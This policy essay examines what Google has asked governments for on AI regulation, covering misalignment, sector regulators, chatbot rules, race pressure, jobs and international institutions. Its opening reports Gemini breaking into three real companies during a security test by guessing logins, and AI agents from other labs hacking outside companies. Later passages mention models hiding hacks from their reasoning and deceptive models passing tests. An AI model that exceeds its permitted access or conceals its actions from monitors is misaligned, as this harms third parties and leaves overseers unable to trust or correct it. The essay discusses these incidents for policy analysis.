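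In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini had broken into real companies' systems during a May test of its hacking skills by the security firm Irregular. The Straits Times, which carried the story as *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), said Gemini found information online, guessed login details and entered three websites that it treated as part of the test. In one case it kept guessing passwords until it got into a protected system. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, wrote that Google confirmed the details and that Gemini reportedly took no information. Kerns attributed the episode to human error, because someone had apparently set up the test incorrectly.

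On this account, the break-ins were mistakes in DeepMind's sense, because Gemini did not know that the websites belonged to outsiders. But Shah and colleagues define knowledge broadly, so if Gemini had clear signs that the websites were real and carried on, "misalignment" would be the better word. The model's logs might show which it was, but outsiders have to rely on what Google says the model thought.

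### What a misalignment request would contain

Google could ask governments for rules on incident reporting, internal use and readable reasoning. Each would address a problem that its own evidence illustrates.

An incident-reporting law would require developers to tell a regulator, within a fixed number of days, when an AI system gets around its restrictions, enters a computer without permission or interferes with its monitors. It would have to cover tests and internal use as well as released products. Developers would also have to keep the logs so that an investigator could determine whether misalignment or a mistake caused the incident.

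Google has come closest to asking for this. In the white paper, Google includes incident reporting in the national framework it thinks leading laboratories need. It wants each developer to have a plan for responding to critical incidents, and notes that it has supported state legislation with reporting requirements. Some state laws cover loss of control. But Google doesn't define an incident, set a deadline or name who should receive the report. A legislator could follow its advice and write a law that covered the May break-ins, or one that left them out because they happened during a contractor's test and reportedly no data was lost.

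Google published the white paper on 25 June without mentioning the break-ins, and the public did not learn of them until September. In the full headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accuses Google of keeping quiet for months. Google may have had good reasons not to publicize the details, such as protecting the three companies, but these would not have prevented it from reporting the break-ins confidentially to a regulator.

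Under rules for internal use, a company that wanted to give a powerful model wide access to the company's code, experiments or computers would first have to notify the regulator, explain why the access was safe, and let an inspector see the logs. It would have to do so again if it expanded that access. Google's own Framework covers some internal uses, but Google has not asked for any of these rules, and in March 2025 it opposed most government checkpoints on development.

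Companies have a reasonable objection to such rules, because an inspector would see valuable research before it became a product. If that research leaked, a company could lose its lead over its competitors. But internal use can also harm people outside the company. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. Regulators could limit the intrusion by inspecting only models with access to sensitive systems, and doing so on the company's premises.

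A government could protect readable reasoning by requiring developers to disclose whether they had rewarded or penalized a model for the content of its reasoning. An auditor could then compare the reasoning with the model's actions, as Google did when it counted hacks that did not appear in the reasoning. Google already avoids such penalties, but it has not asked any government for such a rule either.

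A common disclosure rule could be in Google's interest. A competitor that penalized suspicious reasoning would get a model that appeared to cheat less, and customers might prefer it to a Gemini model whose reasoning showed its shortcuts. The rule would at least let customers find out why the competitor's model looked better behaved.

### Whether the science is too young

A serious argument for leaving misalignment out of legislation is that nobody can yet measure it well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) still listed assessing loss-of-control risk as a subject for research. Only eight months earlier, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) described the company's own approach to misalignment as "exploratory".

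The tests are also changing quickly. Cheng writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet. If Congress had written a fixed list of tests into law at that time, the list would have left this one out.

Google makes a more general version of the argument at the end of the white paper. It cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is new and hard to change once it is established. Google concludes that the government should use "data-driven regulatory approaches, not guesswork". It does not apply this argument to misalignment in particular.

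The argument works well against a law requiring every model to pass an alignment test. A deceptive model might recognize the test and pass, and the government would then certify a dangerous model as safe. Rules about written reasoning could also become outdated, because a future model might do most of its reasoning without writing it down. Legislators could address this by giving such rules an expiry date.

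The lack of an agreed measure of misalignment is a poor argument against incident reporting. A regulator doesn't need one to record that an AI system entered three companies' websites. Without such records, the regulator would have little of the data that Google wants regulation to follow.

Google has accepted that rules can come before good measurements. For misuse, it proposes that until FARO has technical benchmarks, auditors check whether companies follow their own frameworks. Congress could treat misalignment the same way, by requiring every framework to cover loss of control, including during internal use, and having auditors check that companies follow their frameworks. Google's Framework already covers both, so competitors with weaker frameworks would have to do more to comply than Google would.

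## Mistakes: sector regulators and existing law

DeepMind's researchers set mistakes aside as less likely to cause severe harm, but Google's policy staff write about them fairly often. They discuss mistakes in terms of rules for AI "applications", meaning particular uses such as reading X-rays or approving loans. Since 2023 they have mainly argued that the agency already in charge of a field should also regulate AI there.

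### Hub and spoke

In April 2023 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency asked for comments on how to hold AI systems accountable. It received more than 1,400, according to the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?*. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted a new national agency that would license AI developers. Google opposed a "Department of AI" and proposed a hub-and-spoke approach, with a central agency "informing sectoral regulators overseeing AI implementation", as quoted in Competition Policy International's *Google and OpenAI disagree on government oversight of AI*. The hub would be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but cannot enforce them. The spokes would be the regulators with enforcement powers in medicine, banking, transport and other sectors.

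Google's *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, from the same year, went into more detail. Each agency would have to publish guidance on how its existing powers apply to AI, and report regularly on what it lacked the capacity to do. Any company with a "high-risk" system, such as one that could seriously injure people or cut off an essential service, would have to document its known risks, have experts assess it and disclose the results, with some protection for trade secrets. Companies that failed to comply would get a chance to fix the problem before facing penalties. The experts could be a company's own employees, which weakens the plan, but Google was asking for binding rules against mistakes, and those rules would have applied to its own products. The agenda also asked governments to fund alignment research, a request Google did not repeat in March 2025.

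Walker (2024) restated the model a year later in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*. He pointed out that the United States has no "Department of Engines" and no single law for every use of electricity, and he wanted to "make every agency an AI agency". He argued that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it, so legislators should only fill the gaps in existing law.

In the June 2026 white paper, Google still relies on sector regulators but no longer uses the phrase "hub and spoke", and it drops the list of duties for high-risk systems. It now wants a special regulator for frontier models, called FARO, though FARO would be much narrower than a Department of AI. FARO would employ many of the technical experts, and Google doesn't say who would advise a medical or transport regulator.

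### An AI system that misreads a scan

Suppose a company called Medway sells hospitals a tool that looks for tumors in chest scans. Medway built the tool on a general model licensed from a large AI developer. The tool marks a scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and another doctor finds the tumor eight months later.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would act against Medway under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers medical devices. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps doctors make decisions, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The exemption doesn't cover software intended to analyze medical images, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so Medway's tool is a device. The FDA can investigate the failure and, if the danger is serious enough, order a recall. The FDA also generally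 regulates online services that interpret scans directly for consumers, according to the American College of Radiology.

None of this compensates the patient, who would have to sue. Google's *Perspectives on issues in AI governance*, an older policy paper, accepts that the ordinary rules on negligence and product liability cover AI built into products and services. Who should pay depends on what went wrong:

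- The hospital used the tool on a child, although Medway had tested it only on adults and said so. The hospital is mainly at fault.
- Medway tested the tool on one brand of scanner and sold it for use with all of them. Medway is at fault.
- The AI developer changed the general model in an update that made it worse at seeing faint shapes, and told nobody. The developer is at fault, although Medway should perhaps have repeated its own tests.

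These answers follow Google's March 2025 rule that liability should fall on whoever has control. The exemption Google wanted for customers' misuse wouldn't protect the developer in the third case, because nobody misused anything.

The rule is hard to apply. Google distinguishes between developers, deployers and end users, but Medway is both a deployer of the general model and a developer of the medical tool. The patient's lawyer also has to find out which of the three things happened, and the evidence for the third is on the AI developer's computers. A court can order the developer to hand it over, but only if the lawyer thinks to ask. Google's 2023 duty to document and disclose risks would have helped here.

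### Expertise, gaps and shared errors

The best argument for hub and spoke is that mistakes depend heavily on the setting. FDA staff know how to test a diagnostic tool and how a missed tumor can harm a patient. A single AI agency would have to hire similar experts for medicine, then others for banking and railways, or write rules so general that they suited none of these fields. Medway might also have to satisfy two agencies about the same tool, and they might disagree.

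Opponents of a single agency also worry about cost. *Google comes out against a ‘Department of A.I.’*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, warns of a regime in which AI tools are "guilty until proven innocent" and need expensive certification. I find this less persuasive for medicine, where the FDA already demands evidence before many devices go on sale, so leaving AI to it can be the stricter choice.

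Sector regulation works less well when a product falls between regulators. Suppose Medway replaces its tool with a language model that reads the radiologist's written findings and suggests next steps. The new tool analyzes no image, so it may qualify for the 2016 exemption if it meets the other three conditions. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the FDA's January 2026 revision could lead to wider use of language models in radiology. The exemption may be sensible, since a doctor can check written advice more easily than a computer's reading of a scan. But if the doctor is busy and trusts the software, the patient could lose the same eight months, with no device regulator involved.

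A second weakness is that sector regulators may not trace errors to a model that many products share. Suppose an update causes a popular model to misread dates written with the day first. A hospital books a follow-up scan for the wrong month, a bank charges customers late fees they don't owe, and a shipping company misses a customs deadline. Three regulators each see a small, odd error in their own field and have little reason to suspect the model. Tech Policy Press makes a related point about the law, which usually centers on one act, one injured person and one responsible institution, while AI can spread a harm across several companies and many small decisions.

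Walker's comparison with engines suggests a solution he doesn't mention. The United States has no Department of Engines, but the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft engines separately from aircraft, because one bad design can end up in many planes. A hub could do something similar for AI if it collected failure reports from every sector regulator and could require the developer to investigate. This would fit well with the rest of Google's model, but NIST would need new powers from Congress, which Google doesn't request in either Walker's principles or the white paper.

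### Chatbots, watermarks and privacy

Chatbots are a hard case for a model built on sectors, because the same product may help with homework, keep a lonely person company and answer medical questions. When a chatbot encourages a distressed teenager to do something dangerous, that is often a mistake in DeepMind's sense. Google accepts that existing law is not enough here. It asks for these federal rules in the white paper:

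- **Minors.** Platforms would have to take reasonable measures to display persistent disclaimers, filter out sexual or romantic content, stop a chatbot from claiming to be a person, and avoid promoting emotional dependency. Game-like rewards that encourage unhealthy use would be illegal.
- **Self-harm.** A chatbot would have to pause when a user raises suicide or self-harm, and show a page of crisis resources.
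- **Provenance.** Companies would have to take reasonable measures to put machine-readable watermarks and tamper-resistant records of origin in AI-generated media.
- **Privacy.** The government would build on existing privacy law, develop technical standards and reward companies for investing in privacy technology.

The first three are requests for legal duties and are more definite than most of what Google writes about FARO. Google's position on watermarks has changed considerably since March 2025, when it wanted the government to support voluntary standards and warned that a determined person can remove a watermark. A mandate would require little new work from Google, because it already makes a watermark called SynthID and helped develop C2PA, a common format for records of origin. Competitors without such tools would have more to do. The public would still benefit, since a detector that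 recognizes only some companies' images is of limited use. Google also cautions that labels can mislead people into thinking any unlabeled picture is real.

Its privacy proposals are much weaker. Google wants "privacy by innovation", in which companies compete to offer better privacy. This works only if customers can tell which company treats their data well, and most can't. But one technology Google mentions, the *zero-knowledge proof*, could be useful for children's safety. It lets someone prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without revealing their date of birth or anything else. A chatbot company could then apply special rules to children without collecting everyone's identity documents.

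Some of the rules for minors might not survive in court. Hawaii's attorney general advised legislators to remove a similar ban on statements that "simulate emotional dependence" because it was vague and might violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. The CHATBOT Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, faces the same difficulty. It would make AI companies offer "family accounts" that let parents control how children use chatbots. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) describes the bill as an early test of whether such rules can withstand a challenge. Google's white paper, published two months later, argued for giving parents more power but didn't mention the bill.

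### Google and the state chatbot bills

State legislators moved faster. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho closely resembled a new Oregon law, but with changes that helped companies. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. The bills also restricted lawsuits, and the most restrictive let only the state attorney general enforce the rules. They also limited when a company had to apply the rules for children. Arizona's bill, for example, applied those rules only to minors who held an account.

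Google had supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Transformer asked the company about the exemptions and its part in shaping the legislation, but got no reply. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said tech lobbyists commonly give legislators complete bills. An official at Chamber of Progress, a trade association whose members include Google, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The similar wording suggests coordination but doesn't prove that Google wrote the bills, since legislators often copy from one another.

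The evidence from Hawaii is better because Google put its requests in writing. Nahelani Parsons testified for the company on 10 February 2026 in support of SB 3001, which she said would help set a "responsibility floor" for the industry. Her statement is in the same file as *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (Tolentino, 2026), by a lawyer in the state's consumer protection office. The table lists the main amendments Parsons requested.

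| Google's amendment | Its reason | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out AI built into other products | The bill shouldn't cover Google Maps or Gemini in Google Docs | A companion chatbot inside a social network might escape as well |
| Leave out guests who have no account | The rules work only for users who are logged in | Guests would have no protection under the law |
| Delete a subsection on enforcement | It would let individuals sue | The state would have to bring every case under the law |
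| Repeat a required reminder every three hours, not every hour | California and New York use three hours | Fewer interruptions and fewer warnings |
| Start a year after enactment | Companies need time to prepare | Later protection |

The first three requests matter more than the last two, which are ordinary. Google is right that users don't need regular reminders that a document summary isn't human. But the definition it proposed also limited the law to services that "primarily" simulate human conversation, so Maps and Docs probably wouldn't have needed a separate exemption. Google's argument about guests is also too broad, because some protections don't require an account. A chatbot can tell a guest that it is an AI, and Parsons testified that Google already refers users who mention suicide to crisis services "regardless of age".

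Google wanted to delete the subsection on enforcement, but Tolentino asked legislators to strengthen it so that his office could act against violators alongside the attorney general. He also asked for money to hire a technologist to help the office's lawyers understand how AI systems work and what evidence to demand. The need for such funding is a practical problem for hub and spoke, because existing agencies can only take on AI if they have the expertise.

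At the same hearing, Aidgentic, a small company that builds applications on other companies' models, opposed the bill because it would make "operators" responsible for flaws in models they can't change. This is an objection to Google's view of liability. Google complained in 2025 that developers can't see what deployers do with their models. Both companies are partly right, and under Google's own rule about control, Aidgentic has the stronger case when the flaw is in the model itself. But an operator can still add filters, test its product, or decide that the model isn't safe enough for children.

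By mid-March the Hawaii bill exempted chatbots inside other services, according to Transformer. The legislature later gave final approval to a further amended version, according to Hawai'i House Democrats' *HAWAIʻI STATE LEGISLATURE PASSES SB3001 CD1*. Google's support carries some weight under the backing test, because the bill would bind the Gemini app and the trade association NetChoice opposed it as too broad. It carries less weight than full support would, because Google was also trying to exempt some of its other products.

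People can still sue for negligence or product liability unless a statute prevents it. They might argue that a chatbot's design was unreasonably dangerous or that its maker failed to warn users, two of the theories described in Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*. In early March 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that Gemini had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). Google both develops Gemini and offers it to the public, so it can't blame a separate deployer.

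Lawsuits can compensate a family, but they don't always establish what the law requires of other companies. A Florida mother sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. A judge let the case go forward in May 2025, and the parties settled in January 2026, according to an advocacy group's testimony in the same file as testimony from Hawaii's superintendent of education (Hayashi, 2026). Because they settled, no court decided what safeguards the companies should have had.

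## Structural risk: race pressure, jobs and concentrated power

Structural risks often leave no one to sue, because no single party is at fault. Shah and colleagues' examples range from permanent dictatorships to people losing their sense of achievement as AI does more of their work. Google has asked governments for a good deal of help with job losses, but for almost nothing on competition that erodes caution, concentrated wealth and power, the gradual loss of human influence, or failures among many interacting AI agents.

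### Why no developer gains by slowing down alone

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have each finished training a new model. Each can be careful and spend three more months on safety tests, or it can rush. The market is worth $12 billion. If both make the same choice, they split it equally, but if only one rushes, it gets $10 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Each developer that rushes also makes a serious accident more likely, which costs each company $3 billion on average because an accident would put customers off AI in general. The table shows their profits in billions of dollars.

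| | Birch is careful | Birch rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is careful | Alder 6, Birch 6 | Alder −1, Birch 7 |
| Alder rushes | Alder 7, Birch −1 | Alder 0, Birch 0 |

Alder does better by rushing, whatever Birch does. If Birch is careful, Alder earns $7 billion by rushing instead of $6 billion, and if Birch rushes, Alder breaks even instead of losing $1 billion. Birch faces the same choice, so both rush and earn nothing, even though neither has misjudged the danger and each would have earned $6 billion if both had been careful.

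Now suppose a regulator imposes a $2 billion fine on any developer that rushes. Rushing then earns 5 instead of 6, or −2 instead of −1, so both companies are careful and nobody pays the fine. But if the fine applied only to Alder, Birch would still rush and Alder would lose $1 billion. This is why Shah and colleagues leave such problems to new norms or institutions. Alder also has a selfish reason to ask for a rule, as long as it covers Birch too.

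Courts could have a similar effect by making the company that rushed pay for more of the damage. In March 2025, Google asked for developers to be protected from liability for customers' misuse. That protection would weaken the incentive not to rush when an accident involves such misuse.

Real companies have more room for caution than Alder and Birch. They compete repeatedly, can watch each other, and may attract customers by being careful. Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September 2026 even though no law required it to. But Google could still use the model itself, so it gave up less than a developer that stopped building more capable models would.

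In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about a wider set of problems. They expect private companies without shared protocols for regulating themselves to do too little about collective action problems, where everyone would gain from restraint but each does better without it. Seven of the report's 44 authors were affiliated with DeepMind.

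Google's closest request is its suggestion that FARO could address "coordination problems". But in the same passage, Google wants FARO's board to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race". A regulator with that instruction might not slow anyone down. The idea of a coordinated slowdown comes from Hassabis, not Google.

### Job losses

Earlier automation mostly replaced routine work, which reduced the number of middle-wage jobs. AI agents could also replace paralegals, accountants and programmers, according to *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a DeepMind paper about markets in which AI agents trade with each other. The researchers expect new jobs to appear eventually. In the meantime, wages could fall for people whose skills AI can replace, and most of the gains could go to owners of capital and a small group of highly skilled workers. The researchers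 recommend training but warn that retraining programs have "significant limits", and they also want governments to strengthen the safety net.

DeepMind's economists have since compared specific policies. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluated eleven for their effects on welfare and democratic power, their feasibility, and how well they would hold up in different scenarios. A longer DeepMind paper with the same title covers 24 policies and considers scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that barely needs human labor. It recommends a phased strategy based on a negative income tax.

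Under a negative income tax, the government pays people with low incomes and reduces the payment as they earn more. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a reduction of 50 cents for each dollar earned, the payment is:

payment = $12,000 − 0.5 × earnings

Someone with no earnings would receive $12,000, and the payments would stop once earnings reached $24,000. A paralegal whose pay fell from $40,000 to $18,000 would receive $3,000. Ordinary unemployment insurance would usually pay this paralegal nothing, because the paralegal still has a job.

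Google's requests are more modest. In the white paper, it wants better labor data, public money for training that employers run, and incentives for apprenticeships. In April 2026 it also endorsed a package of workforce bills in Congress, and by June the list had grown to 24. Anne Wall, who runs Google's federal government affairs, sorts them into three groups (Wall, in *Google Supports Bipartisan Bills to Prepare U.S. Workforce for AI Transition*):

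- Six would help policymakers measure AI's effects on the economy. One of these is the Economy of the Future Commission Act.
- Eleven would help people learn AI skills or otherwise prepare for changing jobs, for example through apprenticeships and AI education.
- Seven would encourage employers and workers to adopt AI, preferably tools that "empower rather than replace workers".

Google passes the backing test here because it has publicly supported specific bills. But those bills would mostly have the government collect data, pay for training or promote AI, so Google gives up little by supporting them. Some could also bring it customers. For example, the AI Workforce Training Act would give businesses a 30% tax credit for training employees to use AI, according to PPC Land (2026). Wall argues that the more people use AI, the more they look forward to its possibilities, and cites Google's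 annual survey with the polling company Ipsos. PPC Land points out that people who already like technology may simply be more likely to use AI.

These requests deal with the effects of automation rather than its causes. That is reasonable for jobs, since few people want the government to ban useful machines, and a negative income tax also deals with effects. The timing is a more serious problem, because Google says the government may need to strengthen unemployment insurance "if and when evidence shows an uptick in unemployment". This could include wage insurance, which partly makes up for a pay cut, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs.

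Unemployment may be the wrong signal to wait for. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) studied how the economy would change as AI agents became better at individual skills and at working together. According to Imas, DeepMind's director of AGI economics, one of the main findings is that AI's impact will probably appear in wages before employment. If this is right, wage insurance would be most useful before unemployment rises, but under Google's condition the government might not have expanded it yet. Google could fix this by adding falling wages to its condition.

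### Concentrated wealth and power

*Virtual Agent Economies* describes a feedback loop. Richer people and companies can afford more capable agents, which negotiate better deals. The profits then pay for even better agents. In early experiments, more capable agents did get better deals for their users. Tomašev and colleagues fear that the loop could eventually create a class structure that algorithms enforce.

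AI may also allow companies to grow much larger than today's. A company normally stops expanding when managing more work internally costs more than buying it from others. Imas expects that this limit will at some point no longer apply if AI agents can coordinate cheaply with each other.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments subsidize access to AI for people who would otherwise fall behind. They also favor minimum standards that let different companies' systems work together, so that customers don't get stuck with one supplier. A second DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), goes further by proposing measures, including taxes on excessive accumulation, to stop any owner or group of agents from gathering too much power or computing capacity within an agent market.

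In the white paper, Google admits that "AI might concentrate wealth" but proposes no remedy. Instead, it suggests that AI could make blue-collar jobs more valuable and narrow the pay gap with white-collar jobs. That could happen without making wealth less concentrated. If AI cut accountants' pay while electricians' pay stayed the same, the two groups' pay would be more equal, but the owners of AI companies could still take most of the gains.

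Google has a conflict of interest, since a tax on concentrated computing capacity could fall on Google. Legislators may have good reason not to let Google design the remedy, but Google could still say it would accept one.

### Gradual loss of human influence

Shah and colleagues worry about a gradual loss of control over political and economic decisions. They also worry that society's values could stop changing if everyone relied on the same AI assistant for moral decisions.

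Suppose a town's planning office uses an AI system to draft its decisions. The drafts are good, so the planners approve nearly all of them. The town saves money by not replacing planners who retire. Fifteen years later an official still signs every decision, but nobody in the office could write one or notice a bad one. Each step was sensible, and the AI never deceived anyone.

Google wants human oversight of critical employment decisions, but a similar rule for planning would not have helped this town, because a human always signed the decisions. The town would have needed to keep enough skilled planners to reject the system's advice. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, describes a related weakness in human checks on AI agents. There may be too many agents acting for people to realistically review them. The paper proposes certified, independent overseers with authority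 to intervene, supported by automated monitoring.

Shah and colleagues write that structural risks develop slowly enough that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" them. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is hard to reconcile with their own view that AI could automate AI research and leave people little time to react. It is also easy to put off dealing with slow harms. If Google waits for clear evidence before asking for a remedy, the town's planning office may have no planners left to train new ones.

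### Failures among many AI agents

Hammond and colleagues divide failures among AI agents into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when they should be competing. They identify seven factors that make these failures more likely, including private information, networks that spread errors, and feedback loops between systems that adapt to each other.

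For example, several landlords might each use an AI agent to set rents. Economists have found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating, just by watching the market. Tenants could therefore overpay even if each agent passed every safety test on its own. Speed is another danger, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs helped cause a sudden collapse in share prices before people could react.

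*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes separating agent markets from the ordinary economy well enough to stop a crash from spreading. It notes that no single company can do this, because the separation depends on everyone's choices. In their December paper, the researchers add the possibility of "patchwork AGI", in which many limited agents together can do what none could do alone. One agent might find company reports, another extract the figures and a third analyze them. With enough skills in the network, general intelligence could emerge without any developer having built it or tested for it.

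The three papers make several similar policy proposals:

- Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop agents when their activity became dangerous, as stock exchanges pause trading.
- Each agent would have an identity, and in the two DeepMind papers this could be linked to a legal owner.
- New liability rules would cover harm that several agents caused together. The DeepMind researchers would treat a group of agents somewhat like a corporation, which can be liable as a whole.
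- Evaluators would test how agents behave together. Hammond and colleagues think governments could help here, because rival developers may not want to share their systems with each other.

*Distributional AGI Safety* also addresses the problem in the Alder and Birch example. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents may win customers. The researchers suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more and insurance that would cost more for riskier ones. They admit that the central systems needed to enforce such rules would be dangerous if a powerful group, or the agents themselves, took them over.

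Google has requested none of this. In the white paper, it mentions the "agentic ecosystem" only under privacy, where it wants experts to build principles such as user control into agents' protocols. It also doesn't propose testing how different companies' agents interact. FARO would be a natural place for such tests, since its members would include the main developers and its staff could have security clearances.

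### Does anyone at Google own this risk?

Structural risk is arguably neglected. The taxonomy paper, the Frontier Safety Framework and the FARO proposal all largely set it aside, so everyone at Google seems to have left it to someone else.

Google now has people whose job is to think about structural risk. In April 2025, the month of the taxonomy paper, DeepMind was already advertising for a scientist to study AGI's effects on economics, law and education, according to 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist*. In January 2026 it was looking for a chief economist to study subjects including "the distribution of power and resources", as Business Today (2026) reported. The DeepMind Institute, which Hassabis helped introduce, now publishes essays on the economy after AGI. Little of this work has become a request to a government, and *Virtual Agent Economies* carries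 a disclaimer that its views are personal.

Google could support public rules against racing without deciding what every rule should say. One objection is that such requests are not a developer's job. Shah and colleagues rightly say that solutions may need a broad political debate, and many voters would dislike a tax system designed by Google. But Google doesn't limit its other requests to things a developer can build. The white paper calls for an "Eisenhower Highway Program" for the electric grid, a large public project that also requires political debate.

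A better defense of Google is its workforce proposals, which do count and are clearly the responsibility of its federal affairs team. Portable benefits appear in both *Virtual Agent Economies* and the white paper, although the idea is common enough that Google may have got it elsewhere. But better training would not make it safer for Alder to wait three months. Google's researchers propose remedies for race pressure, concentrated power and interacting agents that its policy team has not asked for.

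## Hassabis's calls for international institutions

A national law could stop Alder and Birch from rushing, but it would not bind a competitor in another country. Hassabis has made this point for years. At the Paris summit in February 2025, he said of AI rules that "it has to be international" because otherwise "you'll get nations competing" (Axios, 2025). Google also asks for international action in its policy papers, but mainly to make American AI easier to sell abroad.

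### Three institutions

Between 2023 and 2025, Hassabis sketched three international bodies, each modeled on an existing one.

- **A research center like CERN**, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. Leading scientists would collaborate on the last steps toward AGI. This would mainly help with misalignment and race pressure, because a single project could stop to investigate a suspicious model without losing to a rival.
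- **An inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)**, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An AI inspectorate would look for dangerous projects. It could reduce misuse and misalignment, and also race pressure, since a country can more easily afford to be careful if it knows its rivals are too.
- **A "technical UN"**, in which many countries would decide how to use the most powerful systems. This would address structural risks such as concentrated power.

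None of the three would do much about mistakes, which depend on the setting.

The CERN idea is the most ambitious. A joint center that only studied safety could exist alongside today's companies, but Hassabis has described one that would take over the final years of AGI development. This would end the race only if the center's members stopped building AGI on their own; otherwise the center would be one more competitor. Google and every other leading developer would have to give up control of some of their most valuable work. Axios noted in 2025 that Hassabis had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate.

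### From a world body to a club of democracies

Hassabis became more pessimistic about cooperation as AI advanced. In June 2025 he said cooperation was "looking quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", according to Geo.tv's *International agreement on AI 'hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief*. In April 2026 he told an audience he still wanted more coordination on safety, "although that's very hard with geopolitics as it is today", Fortune (2026) reported.

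His requests also became more modest. At Davos in January 2026, he called for an international understanding on "minimum safety standards for deployment", according to a World Economic Forum transcript. He also wanted "a slightly slower pace" of development, to give society time to adjust. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, called a CERN-like organization "a million years from where we are". When she suggested that the companies could slow down, Anthropic's Dario Amodei answered that they couldn't while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace.

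In another Davos interview, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one. "I think so," he replied, and returned to the idea of a CERN for AI. He is in the same position as Alder, whose willingness changes nothing until someone can guarantee that Birch will comply.

On 17 June 2026, Hassabis and Amodei attended a closed lunch with world leaders at the G7 summit in Évian, France. They called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules, according to two unnamed people cited in Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international testing forum. The lunch produced no binding commitments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) quotes Hassabis as wanting "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally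 cooperate closely with "the international democratic community". A month later, Hassabis published his plan for an American testing body, which he called "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards", according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*.

In about eighteen months, Hassabis went from calling for global institutions to calling for an American body with democratic partners. This retreat is sensible if the alternative is no new institution. Many of the leading developers are American, so an American body could reduce racing among them. But at Davos, Hassabis described the geopolitical competition as primarily between the United States and China. A group of democracies doesn't include China, and ITPro doubts that China would follow an American body's standards.

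### Four models and their weaknesses

DeepMind had studied these choices much earlier. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compared four possible institutions. Three of its 11 authors, including Ho and Dafoe, worked at DeepMind, and the others included researchers from OpenAI and several universities. Ho and colleagues thank Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, for discussion and input, so the executive in charge of Google's policy requests knew about the work, though he may not have agreed with it.

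| Institution | What it would do | Precedents | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on AI's opportunities and risks | The UN's climate science panel | Little research to summarize, and political pressure on the experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | The bodies for civil aviation, money laundering and nuclear energy | Standards take too long to write, and countries may not join |
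| Frontier AI Collaborative | Build or buy advanced AI and give more countries access | The vaccine alliance Gavi, and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | It could spread dangerous technology, and access alone may not help poor countries much |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to work on technical safety | CERN and the fusion project ITER | Companies may refuse access to their models, and could lose their own safety researchers |

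Hassabis's CERN combines parts of the Safety Project and the Collaborative, while his inspectorate would do the Governance Organization's most difficult job, checking compliance.

Ho and colleagues describe several levels of checking. At the weakest level, countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stronger body would examine whether each country had adopted good rules and was enforcing them. The strongest would find and inspect large data centers. The best reason to think an AI inspectorate could work is that training an advanced model takes so much computing power that the project would be hard to hide.

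But this advantage shrinks over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1 million in four years. An inspectorate could monitor the few projects at the frontier, but it would gradually lose track of people reproducing capabilities that were at the frontier four years earlier. It would therefore be more useful against a race between major powers than against misuse by small groups.

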